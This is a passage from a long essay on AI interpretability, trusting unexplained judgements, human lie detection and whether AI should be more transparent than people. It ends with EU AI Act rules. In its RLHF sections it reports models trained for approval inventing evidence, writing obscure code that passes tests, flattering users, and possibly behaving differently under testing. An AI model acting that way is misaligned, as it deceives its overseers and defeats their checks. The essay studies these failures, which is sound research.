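The readable names also come from people, because the systems use language models that learned to write code from human programmers. A law about zombies therefore gets a name like ZombieMovementLaw. Such names help if they are accurate. The parameters called max and min misled Gemma about a very short function, and a reader of 4,000 lines will rely on names far more. A learned program about something nobody had a word for would get either an arbitrary name or a familiar but misleading one.

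### Must a powerful model be unreadable?

A video game is a very small world, and Ruthenis wants a model of the real one. The theorem that a commenter cited against this plan, from Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, concerns programs that predict the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity K of a program or a sequence is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. Legg proves that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n, then

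K(p) > n − c

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on p or n.

For any predictor, the proof builds a binary sequence in which each digit is the opposite of the predicted one, so the predictor is wrong every time. Generating this sequence takes only the predictor and a few lines of code, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that never fails on sequences of complexity below n must itself have a complexity of about n.

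This result is too weak to support the objection. It applies to predictors that can handle every sequence up to some limit of complexity, including the one constructed to make the predictor fail, whereas a world-model only has to predict our world. Legg also shows that a very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always outputs 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in 0s forever, however complex its beginning.

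A complex program can also be readable, as another of Legg's proofs shows. To prove that his powerful predictors exist, he describes one in a paragraph. It runs every program up to a certain length side by side and predicts whatever the programs that have matched the sequence so far would write next. All of its complexity beyond that paragraph is in a single huge number, the count of those programs that never stop producing digits. Anyone can understand how this predictor works, but it would be hopelessly slow, and reading it would teach nobody anything about the world. So even a readable program may not contain knowledge that people can use.

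Ruthenis's comparison with Wikipedia works well for looking up facts. Prediction is harder because it depends on how the facts combine. Someone can read Wikipedia's pages on interest rates, oil and elections and still have no idea what inflation will be next year. Another commenter on *Research Agenda* similarly argued that splitting something into simple parts does not make the whole simple, since even very small computer programs can behave in complicated ways. The commenter suggested calling a part useful only if it is much simpler than the whole and lets people prove important things about the whole much faster than they could by running it. This is a good test, but nobody has yet applied it to a model of anything as large as an economy.

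Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical doubt in an online debate about learned programs. He readily accepted that a program that recognises handwritten characters could be readable. But he expected a model of the whole world to be perhaps a billion times more complicated, and doubted that people could still read its structure at that size. It would cover everything from the colour of tyres to when to try a particular inequality in a mathematical proof. He also asked who would supply the labels, since nobody has English names for the intuitions the physicist Edward Witten uses in mathematics or those Martin Luther King Jr. used in writing a speech.

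Byrnes's opponent pointed to large symbolic models that people use, such as the Unity game engine, Pixar's software for simulating light and a simulator of how epidemics spread around the world. No single person understands all of any of these, but teams maintain them, so size alone doesn't make a model unusable. However, people wrote these models, choosing and naming the parts as they went. The opponent conceded that getting a machine to do the same was the difficult part. Byrnes agreed that readable models could be useful, and claimed only that they would be too simple for artificial general intelligence.

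Another commenter argued that computing power grows much faster than the supply of human labour, so developers will always get more from scaling up unreadable systems. Ruthenis answered that the plan would automate everything except the last step, in which people make sense of a finished model, and that language models could help with that too. They probably could, but an overseer would then rely on one AI system's account of another's world-model and would have to check that account as well.

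### A conjecture about what people can understand

These disputes rest on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise to new cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture and argue that attempts to explain neural networks from the inside can't succeed without it. The preprint of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes a strong form, which says people can understand everything that matters for a system's behaviour, from a weak form, which says they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to systems within some class of explanatory complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for later work to define.

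The conjecture is hard to refute until someone defines the class it covers, because a defender could dismiss any counterexample as outside that class. Failing to understand a particular network wouldn't refute it either. The Othello network's representation of the board, for example, looked harder to read than it was until somebody tried labelling the pieces "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

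The evidence from chess is mixed. McGrath and colleagues found human concepts in a program that had never been trained on human games, as we would expect if the conjecture is right. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level. Probes detected concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65% in its deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper representations as alien. They may be, but the later layers also have to turn an assessment of the position into a choice of move, and the network might well discard a concept after using it. The low accuracy shows only that the probes did not find the human concepts there, and people might still be able to learn whatever replaced them.

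Schut and colleagues' results with grandmasters can't settle whether the conjecture is true, because the researchers had already discarded nearly every candidate concept that another network couldn't readily learn. A fairer test would sample concepts in proportion to how much they affect AlphaZero's play, whether or not they seem teachable, and give people plenty of time, examples and chances to experiment. If players still couldn't predict the effects of the important concepts, and every description that improved their predictions had to be longer in proportion to the improvement, that would be evidence against the conjecture. The freezing point of methanol, which people can calculate but not explain intuitively, already looks like such a case.

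## When intuition that cannot be examined deserves trust

If people can't follow everything an AI system has learned, an overseer will sometimes have to decide whether to rely on a judgement that nobody can explain. Patients and employers already make this decision about human experts. A doctor who says a child looks seriously ill may be right without being able to say how she knows.

Two psychologists, Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman, worked out together when such judgements deserve trust. Klein had spent much of his career studying experts with good intuitions, while Kahneman had spent much of his showing how intuitions go wrong. They expected to disagree, but after several years they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) that they agreed on most of the question.

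### Firefighters and nurses

In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of firefighting crews make decisions. Commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. Commanders imagined carrying out the option and went ahead if nothing seemed wrong with it. Otherwise they changed the plan or moved on to the next idea. They could work this way because they had learned from more than a decade of real and imagined fires to recognise how flames would spread or when a house was about to collapse.

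Other researchers studied nurses who cared for newborns in intensive care. The nurses could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. By asking about particular babies, the researchers were able to write down much of this tacit knowledge. They collected a range of signs, some of them not yet in the nursing or medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which became a training programme.

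Kahneman and Klein don't report how often the nurses raised false alarms, and interviews about memorable cases would tend to miss them. The study is better evidence that the nurses had noticed something real than that a doctor should act on all their hunches.

### What makes an intuition trustworthy

Kahneman and Klein adopt the economist Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is just recognition. Something in the situation reminds the expert of information that supplies the answer. A nurse recognises an infection much as a small child recognises a dog.

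Recognition can work only if the environment contains valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert also needs a chance to learn these cues through long practice, with quick feedback that is hard to misread. Neither condition requires the expert to know what the cues are.

Stock-picking fails for lack of cues, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, its price would already have risen. Long-term political forecasting seems to fail for a similar reason. Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts for many years and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. But uncertainty alone does not rule out skill. A good poker player loses many hands but still learns which bets are favourable.

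People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. One early twentieth-century physician often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and he didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Even a real skill may cover less than it seems to. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors who are good at checking unpaid invoices may be much worse at spotting fraud. An experienced fire commander's intuition could fail in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding.

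### Why confidence is not on the list

As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each one and could tell how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as strongly that he knew the next candidate.

People tend to be confident when their information fits together well, even if it is poor. Three rumours from the same source can feel like three pieces of evidence. A wrong answer can also come to mind as easily as a right one. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents. It costs 5 cents, as anyone can check in a few seconds, but about half the students at top American universities got it wrong, and up to 90% did elsewhere.

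Some experts seem to know their limits. Weather forecasters and engineers often refuse to answer questions outside their area, and Kahneman and Klein connect this with professions that have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Confidence is therefore most informative where people have had good feedback, but an outsider who knows about that feedback already has a better reason to trust them than their confidence.

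### Experts against formulas

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by experts, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The studies covered outcomes such as success at college and whether a criminal would reoffend. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but they were more accurate in almost every case.

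William Grove and colleagues published a much larger comparison in 2000, covering 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and the expert did better in 8, so the formula at least matched the expert in 94% of the studies.

Kahneman and Klein do not think this shows that experts are incompetent. Most of these tasks had only weak cues, and the formulas were often wrong too. The studies did not find cases in which clinicians had missed a strong, simple cue that a formula used. Formulas did better largely because they always give the same answer for the same information, and people do not.

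In 1970, Lewis Goldberg published a study in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The study used 861 patients whose diagnoses were already known. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements without using the true diagnoses. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated.

The arithmetic makes this less mysterious. Suppose a clinician's judgement J is the sum of a consistent part F, which the formula captures, and a random part E, which has nothing to do with the true diagnosis T. Then

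r(J, T) = r(F, T) × s_F / s_J

where r is a correlation and s_F and s_J measure how widely F and J vary. If the formula's correlation with the truth is 0.40 and random variation makes up half the variance of the clinician's judgements, then s_F / s_J is about 0.71 and the clinician's correlation is only 0.28. The formula wins by leaving out the noise.

This assumes that everything the formula leaves out is noise. Meehl gave the example of a formula that correctly predicts which evenings a man will go to the cinema, until he breaks his leg. Anyone who knows about the broken leg should overrule the formula. But the studies suggest that such exceptions are too rare to make up for experts' inconsistency, or that experts think they have found one far more often than they have.

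These results are encouraging for readable AI systems, because the readable method was usually at least as accurate as the unreadable one. But somebody had already chosen the information and turned it into numbers. A formula can add up 11 test scores, but it relies on a nurse to notice that a baby's colour is slightly wrong. Formulas also need a measurable outcome, plenty of similar cases and fairly stable conditions. Kahneman and Klein therefore want people to keep supervising formulas, but warn that people become less vigilant when a machine is in charge.

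### Reliability without an explanation

Process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, supports this kind of trust. According to this philosophical theory, a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. By that standard, a nurse with reliable hunches was justified in believing that a baby had an infection before anybody had listed the signs.

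A year later Laurence BonJour objected with the example of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence of his power. Norman suddenly comes to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but most people feel that he isn't justified in believing it. Whatever this shows about justification in general, an overseer with no evidence that an AI system was reliable would be in Norman's position, so reliability can replace an explanation only if somebody has checked it.

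In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply reliabilism to computer simulations, which may involve too many calculations for anyone to follow. Their view, which they call computational reliabilism, describes four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable: tests of the program and its results, checks that small changes in its assumptions don't overturn the results, its record of successes and failures, and the knowledge of the experts who build and use it.

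Durán later extended computational reliabilism to algorithms in general in *Beyond transparency* (2025), using the example of a program that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. The rival view bases justification on access to the program's inner workings, and Durán argues that it could justify someone in accepting the program's verdicts. Computational reliabilism would reject them because the program is unreliable. Durán is right that people can follow every step of a bad method. But looking inside might also reveal that the program relies on something irrelevant, such as whether the suspect is smiling, so the example supports testing programs more than it supports leaving them unexamined.

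The most serious objection is that a good record is weak evidence of how a system will perform in new conditions. Suppose a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of such a record would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Testers can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate is lower than that, even if they don't know how the system works. But this calculation only holds for future cases that resemble the tests.

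An explanation of why a method works can help people see when it will fail. An engineer who knows that a formula for the strength of a beam assumes cold steel will not rely on it during a fire, whereas someone who has seen only the formula's good record might. A reliabilist could reply that explanations can be wrong too, and that testers can deliberately include unusual conditions. That reply is reasonable for a bridge but less reassuring for an advanced AI system, which may be able to tell a test from real use and behave differently in each.

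### When the overseer's judgement is the intuition

People who oversee AI systems rely on their own unexplained judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and say which they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these preferences, then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. People often choose the better answer at a glance and may not know why they chose it.

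These judgements have known biases. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable.

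Overseers also have to judge whether a system is being honest, and people are surprisingly bad at this with one another. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies. Police officers, judges and other supposed experts did no better than anyone else in 20 direct comparisons, and confident people aren't noticeably better either.

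At these rates, an accusation is almost worthless as evidence when lies are rare. If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, someone with average accuracy would catch about 5 and wrongly reject about 386 truths. Only about 1 in 80 of their accusations would be correct, compared with 1 in 100 if they accused at random. People would probably accuse others less often outside a laboratory, but they would then miss more lies.

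Hartwig and Bond (2011) found in *Why do lie-catchers fail?* that people miss lies mostly because the real signs of lying are weak, not because they look for the wrong ones. People often say that liars avoid eye contact, but eye contact had little to do with whom they judged to be lying. They were more influenced by whether someone seemed incompetent or ambivalent, and the signs they used overlapped heavily with the real ones. In Kahneman and Klein's terms, the environment lacks valid cues, so more practice wouldn't help much.

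An overseer reading a chatbot's answers can't see a face, but that probably matters little, since Bond and DePaulo found that people judged written transcripts about as well as sound recordings or films with sound. The overseer can also do things these experiments didn't allow, such as asking the same question a hundred times or reading the model's activations. But feedback is still hard to get. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors for AI, defines a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false when it makes it, so an overseer who later learns that an answer was wrong still doesn't know whether the model was lying or mistaken.

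### Training for approval

If people can't always tell a good answer from a convincing one, training a model on their approval might make its answers more convincing without making them better. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported evidence that this happens in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human ratings. For the stories, they tried one reward model based on ratings of similar answers and another based on general preferences between chatbots. People then judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question about a story and ten for each program.

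| | Stories, ratings of similar answers | Stories, general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' errors, before and after training | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Increase in wrong answers that people accepted | 24.1 points | 23.5 points | 18.3 points |

The models hardly became more accurate. Some answers about the stories included invented evidence, and some of the programs were harder to read but still passed the simple tests people tried.

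Later work has weakened this result considerably. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good. The model being trained saw only a short piece of each story, too little to work out the answer in about 86 to 88% of cases. When they reran the general-preference version with the whole story and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions. They found similar but milder problems in the programming task, and doubted that these explained most of the result there.

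In a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique, the original researchers said they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real evaluators don't have time to check long documents. That is true of many evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained should be unable to find the answer, and the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary practice. This leaves a narrower conclusion, that training is likely to favour persuasion when the model can't find the right answer and whoever rewards it can't check. Chandna and his co-authors accept that the general risk is real. It may well grow as AI systems take on work that few people can check.

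*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a test involving marketplace products, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. So satisfaction ratings and misleading language can increase together, though this doesn't show that the language caused the higher ratings.

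Feedback strongly affects whom people trust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and some always for the wrong one. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistants 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the misleading ones. Without that feedback, the assistants that were always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the ones that were always right 38%. People can apparently learn whom to trust within five conversations if they find out the correct answers. But an overseer can't so easily find out whether a system has bad aims.

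### A chess master, a nurse and an evaluator

Kahneman and Klein's conditions can be applied to three people who each have a strong feeling they can't explain. A chess master feels that a move is good, a nurse that a baby is ill, and an evaluator that an advanced AI system has bad aims.

| | Chess master | Intensive-care nurse | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid cues | Yes, because the rules never change and similar patterns keep returning | Mostly, because infections affect babies in similar ways | Unknown, and they may differ from one system to the next |
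| Practice | Around 10,000 hours | Years of caring for sick babies | Few or no confirmed cases |
| Feedback | Usually within the same game | Usually within days, from tests or the baby's condition | Possibly never, or only after serious harm |

The chess master deserves trust about chess, and the nurse deserves enough trust for someone to order a blood test. The evaluator has not earned any trust on this basis, however experienced or sincere. People also judge one another's aims on thin evidence, but they are judging minds much like their own. The evaluator may still be right, and a hunch may be a good reason to investigate, but the absence of a hunch should not reassure anyone.

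Evaluators could also be in the same position as the physician with unwashed hands. Suppose they notice that systems with bad aims tend to sound evasive, and engineers train the next system not to sound evasive. The evaluators will then see fewer suspicious answers, whether or not the system's aims have improved, and may conclude that their judgement is working.

Researchers could give evaluators better practice by training some systems to have particular bad aims, hiding which ones, and telling the evaluators afterwards whether they were right. The feedback would be prompt, but planted bad aims may not resemble those that arise by accident. Wen and colleagues found that a probe that was almost perfect at detecting deliberately planted flaws in a model's programs did no better than chance on the misleading answers in their own experiment. Problems with that experiment make it hard to say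 how general the failure is, but a good score on planted cases doesn't guarantee success on others. Evaluators could still earn trust for the kinds of bad aims they had practised on, if somebody counted their false alarms as well as their successes.

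## Whether AI should be more transparent than people

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that it is inconsistent to reject an AI system just because nobody can fully explain its decisions, since hospitals and courts rely on nurses and judges whose hunches nobody can fully explain either. They were discussing programs that help decide who gets bail, a loan or an insurance payment. In 2018, a committee of the British House of Lords had said that no AI system should substantially affect someone's life unless it could explain its decisions fully and satisfactorily. The committee wanted regulators to be able to insist on more transparent systems in fields such as medicine and law, even if those systems were somewhat less accurate.

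### The double-standard argument

The argument of Zerilli and colleagues comes down to this:

1. People who make important decisions are opaque, because they cannot observe much of what produces those decisions.
2. We accept their decisions anyway if they give ordinary reasons.
3. AI systems can give reasons of the same kind, and can be at least as transparent as people.
4. Demanding more transparency of AI systems is therefore a double standard.

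Zerilli and colleagues cite psychological research on false explanations to show that people are opaque, and add examples from offices and courtrooms. They quote a researcher who thinks that people checking credit applications decide largely in the first few seconds, and favour a well-dressed applicant over an unshaven one. A review of legal studies found that hostile news coverage of a defendant affects judges about as much as jurors, although most of them try hard to be impartial. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to justify it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness told the truth, so some of the most important judgements in a trial get almost no review.

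This probably makes people look a little more opaque than they are, since people in the later experiments on homes and films were fairly accurate about what had mattered to them.

Zerilli and colleagues base their view of what counts as a sufficient explanation on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways to explain what something does. We can describe its physics, describe how its parts work together, or treat it as having beliefs and desires, which Dennett called the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her evening far better than a list of what her neurons did. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of AI decisions should be at a similar level. A car insurer that uses an AI system to set rates might tell a driver which facts counted most against him, or that he would have got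 the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. Engineers can find this out by varying the system's inputs, without examining its internal workings.

Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanation, and they think higher-stakes decisions should require more transparency, whether a person or a machine makes them. They object only to holding AI to a stricter standard just because it is a machine, and would accept a stricter standard if AI became far more accurate and less biased than people.

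The argument's weak point is the inference from accepting people to accepting equally transparent machines. That inference holds only if we accept people because of the reasons they state, but we may accept them mainly because of other things we know about them.

### Equally opaque, but not equally safe

Hill develops this objection in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He grants that AI systems can be as transparent as people, but argues that they differ in what remains hidden. All tins of food are equally hard to see into, but someone who has eaten hundreds of tins of the same soup has little reason to ask what is in the next. Human brains evolved slowly in similar environments, so the hidden processes in one person are much like those in another. AI systems, by contrast, change quickly, and developers train them on different data for different purposes.

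Hill's most extreme case is a system that follows its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, a standard example among people who worry that AI could destroy humanity. A human manager's hidden thoughts won't lead to that decision. If an AI system could also give plausible reasons for its decisions, they would only help disguise the danger. His more ordinary case is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI system trained on their decisions may find new ways to discriminate and hide them better.

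Hill denies that this is a double standard. If new kinds of humans appeared who changed as fast as AI systems and might care as little about the rest of us, he would not trust them with our decisions either. He would judge both by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are.

"Safe" is relative here, since people with ordinary brains have started wars and committed genocide. Uniformity also has a drawback, because if every judge shares a bias, a second judge won't correct it on appeal. In one respect, a single AI model is far more uniform than humanity, since every copy contains the same numbers until the developer changes them. The instability is mostly between one model and the next. Still, Hill is right that we know much less about what an unfamiliar AI system might do than about what an unfamiliar accountant might do.

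But this is an argument for more evidence, and that evidence doesn't all have to come from transparency. If testers could establish that a system's hidden processes were stable and safe, the system would pass Hill's own test even though it was still opaque.

### A faulty sensor and a full moon

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe two situations in which they think we should ask for more transparency from AI than from people. In the first, people need an explanation of the system's design. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed in 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its flight-control software relied on a single sensor to measure the angle of the aircraft, and when the sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. Engineers who want to prevent another crash need to know about the single sensor. It is fair to say that the software "believed" the nose was too high and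 "decided" to lower it, but that description leaves out the sensor.

People sometimes need explanations of this kind too. When a neurological disorder makes someone swear involuntarily, a doctor attributes it to the disorder, not to a wish to offend. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept this, but reply that engineers can often explain a program's design, while neuroscientists usually can't explain a brain's. Engineers can also change a program, so they are more responsible for what it does. On this view, everyone should be as transparent as they reasonably can be, and AI systems should be more transparent because they can be. Zerilli and colleagues could accept most of that. It is harder to say how transparent AI systems can be, because nobody wrote the rules inside a neural network the way programmers wrote the aircraft's software.

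Günther and Kasirzadeh's second situation is a network whose decisions can't be explained by human kinds of reasons. Suppose an image classifier recognises dogs partly by raising the value of one pixel to the seventh power and dividing it by the cube of another. No ordinary belief, such as that dogs have four legs, corresponds to this calculation. Dennett thought it made sense to attribute beliefs to a system only when doing so helps predict its behaviour, and here it may not. They conclude that people have to study the network's design instead, because a simplified account in ordinary words may not match what the network does.

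People can also give poor explanations of how they recognise things. A woman who says she knew an animal was a dog because it had four legs and a tail has given a reason that fits a cat equally well, and she can't describe her own visual processing. But other people see much as she does, so they can guess which pictures will fool her. They can't rely on that similarity to predict a neural network's mistakes. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) mentions Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. A passenger who had been told that the car slows for orange lights would have had a correct explanation, but no warning that it might mistake the moon for one.

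### Living up to a stated reason

People may also differ from AI systems in how they behave after giving a reason. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) argues that someone who states a reason usually takes on a commitment to act on it. For example, a recruiter might say she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires somebody with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will complain. To avoid this, she begins to give experience the weight she said she gave it. Even if her explanation was false when she gave it, it becomes a better guide to what she does next. Philosophers call this mindshaping.

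Peters finds support in the choice blindness experiments, which other writers cite as evidence that people are opaque. In one follow-up, people who had defended a face they had not chosen then chose that face when they saw the pair again. There was a similar effect when people argued for political answers of theirs that had been altered.

An AI explanation may have no such effect on later decisions. Peters describes a common arrangement in which a second, simpler program observes an opaque system and infers plausible reasons for its decisions. Suppose the opaque system uses prisoners' ethnicity to predict whether they will reoffend, but the second program reports that it uses age, because the two are correlated in the records. Repeating that explanation won't make it more accurate, because the second program has no influence on the opaque system. A human official who claimed to use age would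 be under some pressure to do so.

Savulescu, Babic and Cohen make the related objection that explanations constructed after the fact are presented as giving a motivating reason but give a normative one at most. A motivating reason is what moved someone to act, whereas a normative reason would justify the act whether or not it moved anyone. If Peters is right, the recruiter can turn her normative reason into a motivating one by sticking to it.

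Peters makes a similar point about intuition. A doctor's quick judgement may have begun as a rule that she learned, discussed and practised until she no longer had to think about it, whereas a neural network mostly finds its own correlations in data. But Peters admits that people pick up stereotypes the same way they pick up good professional habits.

The evidence for how often people later act on the reasons they give is weak. Peters infers the frequency partly from how rarely people accuse one another of inconsistency, but hardly anyone keeps a record of the decisions of a recruiter, who can give each rejected applicant a different respectable reason. Peters also knew of no study that had compared how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions. Even if a recruiter always acted on her stated reason afterwards, that would help only future applicants, and the first applicant still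 wouldn't know why she was rejected.

Language models have also made the contrast less sharp, because they often give reasons for their own answers. A stated reason stays in the conversation and can influence the model's later answers there, but it doesn't affect other conversations unless someone stores it or trains the model on it. Developers could also train a model to act on the reasons it states. Peters thinks forcing an opaque system to follow a simple explanation would generally make it less accurate, but the effect depends on the task.

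His warning about trust still applies. People learn from childhood to expect that someone who gives a reason will try to act consistently with it. An AI system that explains itself in the same style benefits from that expectation, whether or not anything makes it act consistently with the reasons it gives.

### Reasons owed to the public

Jocelyn Maclure draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of public reason, which holds that political power should rest on reasons that citizens with different religions and values could all accept. Maclure concludes that an organisation that automates decisions about people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities should have a legal duty to show that it can explain and justify them. He thinks this duty applies even though human minds are also opaque. As Peters summarises his argument, institutions can make up for the limits of individual minds, because judges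 and officials work under shared rules and other people check what they do.

Zerilli and colleagues had already questioned how well institutions do this, because appeals are limited and groups may accept poor reasons. They cite an experiment in which people were more willing to let someone jump a queue for a photocopier if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is hardly a reason. This is weak evidence about courts, as they partly concede. In the original experiment, the empty reason also no longer helped when the person had 20 pages to copy.

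Da Silva gives a better answer, which is that public reason requires a justification for letting an AI system make or support a decision, but doesn't require the system itself to be explainable. A hospital could tell patients that it uses an opaque system because careful trials found that it misses fewer tumours, and most patients would probably think that a good reason. That kind of reason would be much less satisfactory to a prisoner refused parole. If he learns only that the system is right nine times out of ten, he can't point out that it has confused him with his brother. He needs a reason that refers to his case, as well as the public justification for using the system.

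### What explanations might cost

The strongest defence of the double-standard argument is that demanding explanations can hurt the people the demand is meant to protect. Buijsman describes Alex John London making this case for medicine, where doctors have often used treatments successfully before anyone knew why they worked. Suppose 1,000 patients have a cancer that an opaque system detects in 95% of cases and a readable one in 90%. Choosing the readable system would mean missing 50 more cancers, which would be hard to justify to those patients on the grounds that their doctors understood the program.

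Developers do not always have to choose between explainability and accuracy. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear tendency for more explainable systems to be less accurate. The objection does not apply where an explainable system performs equally well.

Another advantage of AI systems is that testers can use identical copies. They can submit 10,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and give each application to a fresh copy that has no memory of the others. A loan officer would get tired or notice the test. Maya Krishnan, another philosopher whom Buijsman discusses, argues that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without an explanation of the system. Testing outcomes answers part of Hill's worry about racism, since even a new kind of discrimination may show up as unequal results, provided that testers compare the right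 groups. It helps much less with the paper clip example, because testers can't safely let a system destroy the world to measure how often it would.

Buijsman replies that an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions if a person has the final say. In one study he reviews, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with AI help. Those with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they relied on their system and made less effort.

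In another study, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They got 55.5% right without help and 53.9% with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. They kept their own answer in 72% of disagreements, but stubbornness alone can't explain the result, because accepting the advice in a random 28% of disagreements would have raised their accuracy by about 8 or 9 percentage points. Either they changed their minds at the wrong times, or the system was less than 86% accurate on the reviews they saw.

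Studies like these show that opaque advice can go to waste or make people careless, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman himself thinks that today's explanations usually fall short. He suggests giving AI systems roles in which a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a system might tell a doctor which scan to look at again, and the doctor could then point to a shadow on it.

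### What the law asks

Courts and public bodies commonly have to give reasons for their decisions, partly so that people can challenge them. Appeal courts do not examine what happened in the judge's brain. The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems similarly in some ways and more strictly in others.

- **Article 13** requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page. As the same site's *Recital 72* explains, lawmakers were concerned about how opaque and complex some systems are.
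- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They should be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and override or stop it.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, in areas such as jobs and credit. As set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the organisation must explain what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

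An amending law signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex delays Articles 13 and 14. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but developers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

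The right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date as given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. But people may not be able to use it until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply before then.

Article 86 requires something close to what Zerilli and colleagues recommended. Its effect will depend largely on how organisations interpret "main elements". BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must help people challenge a decision, which a vague list of factors would not do.

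The law goes further for regulators. The amending law lets the EU's AI Office order companies to provide access to certain AI systems and explanations of them, mainly where one company developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. This is a higher demand than the law makes of people, but Günther and Kasirzadeh's point justifies it, since a company can give inspectors access to its system and a judge can't give them comparable access to her mind.

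### From a decision to a world-model

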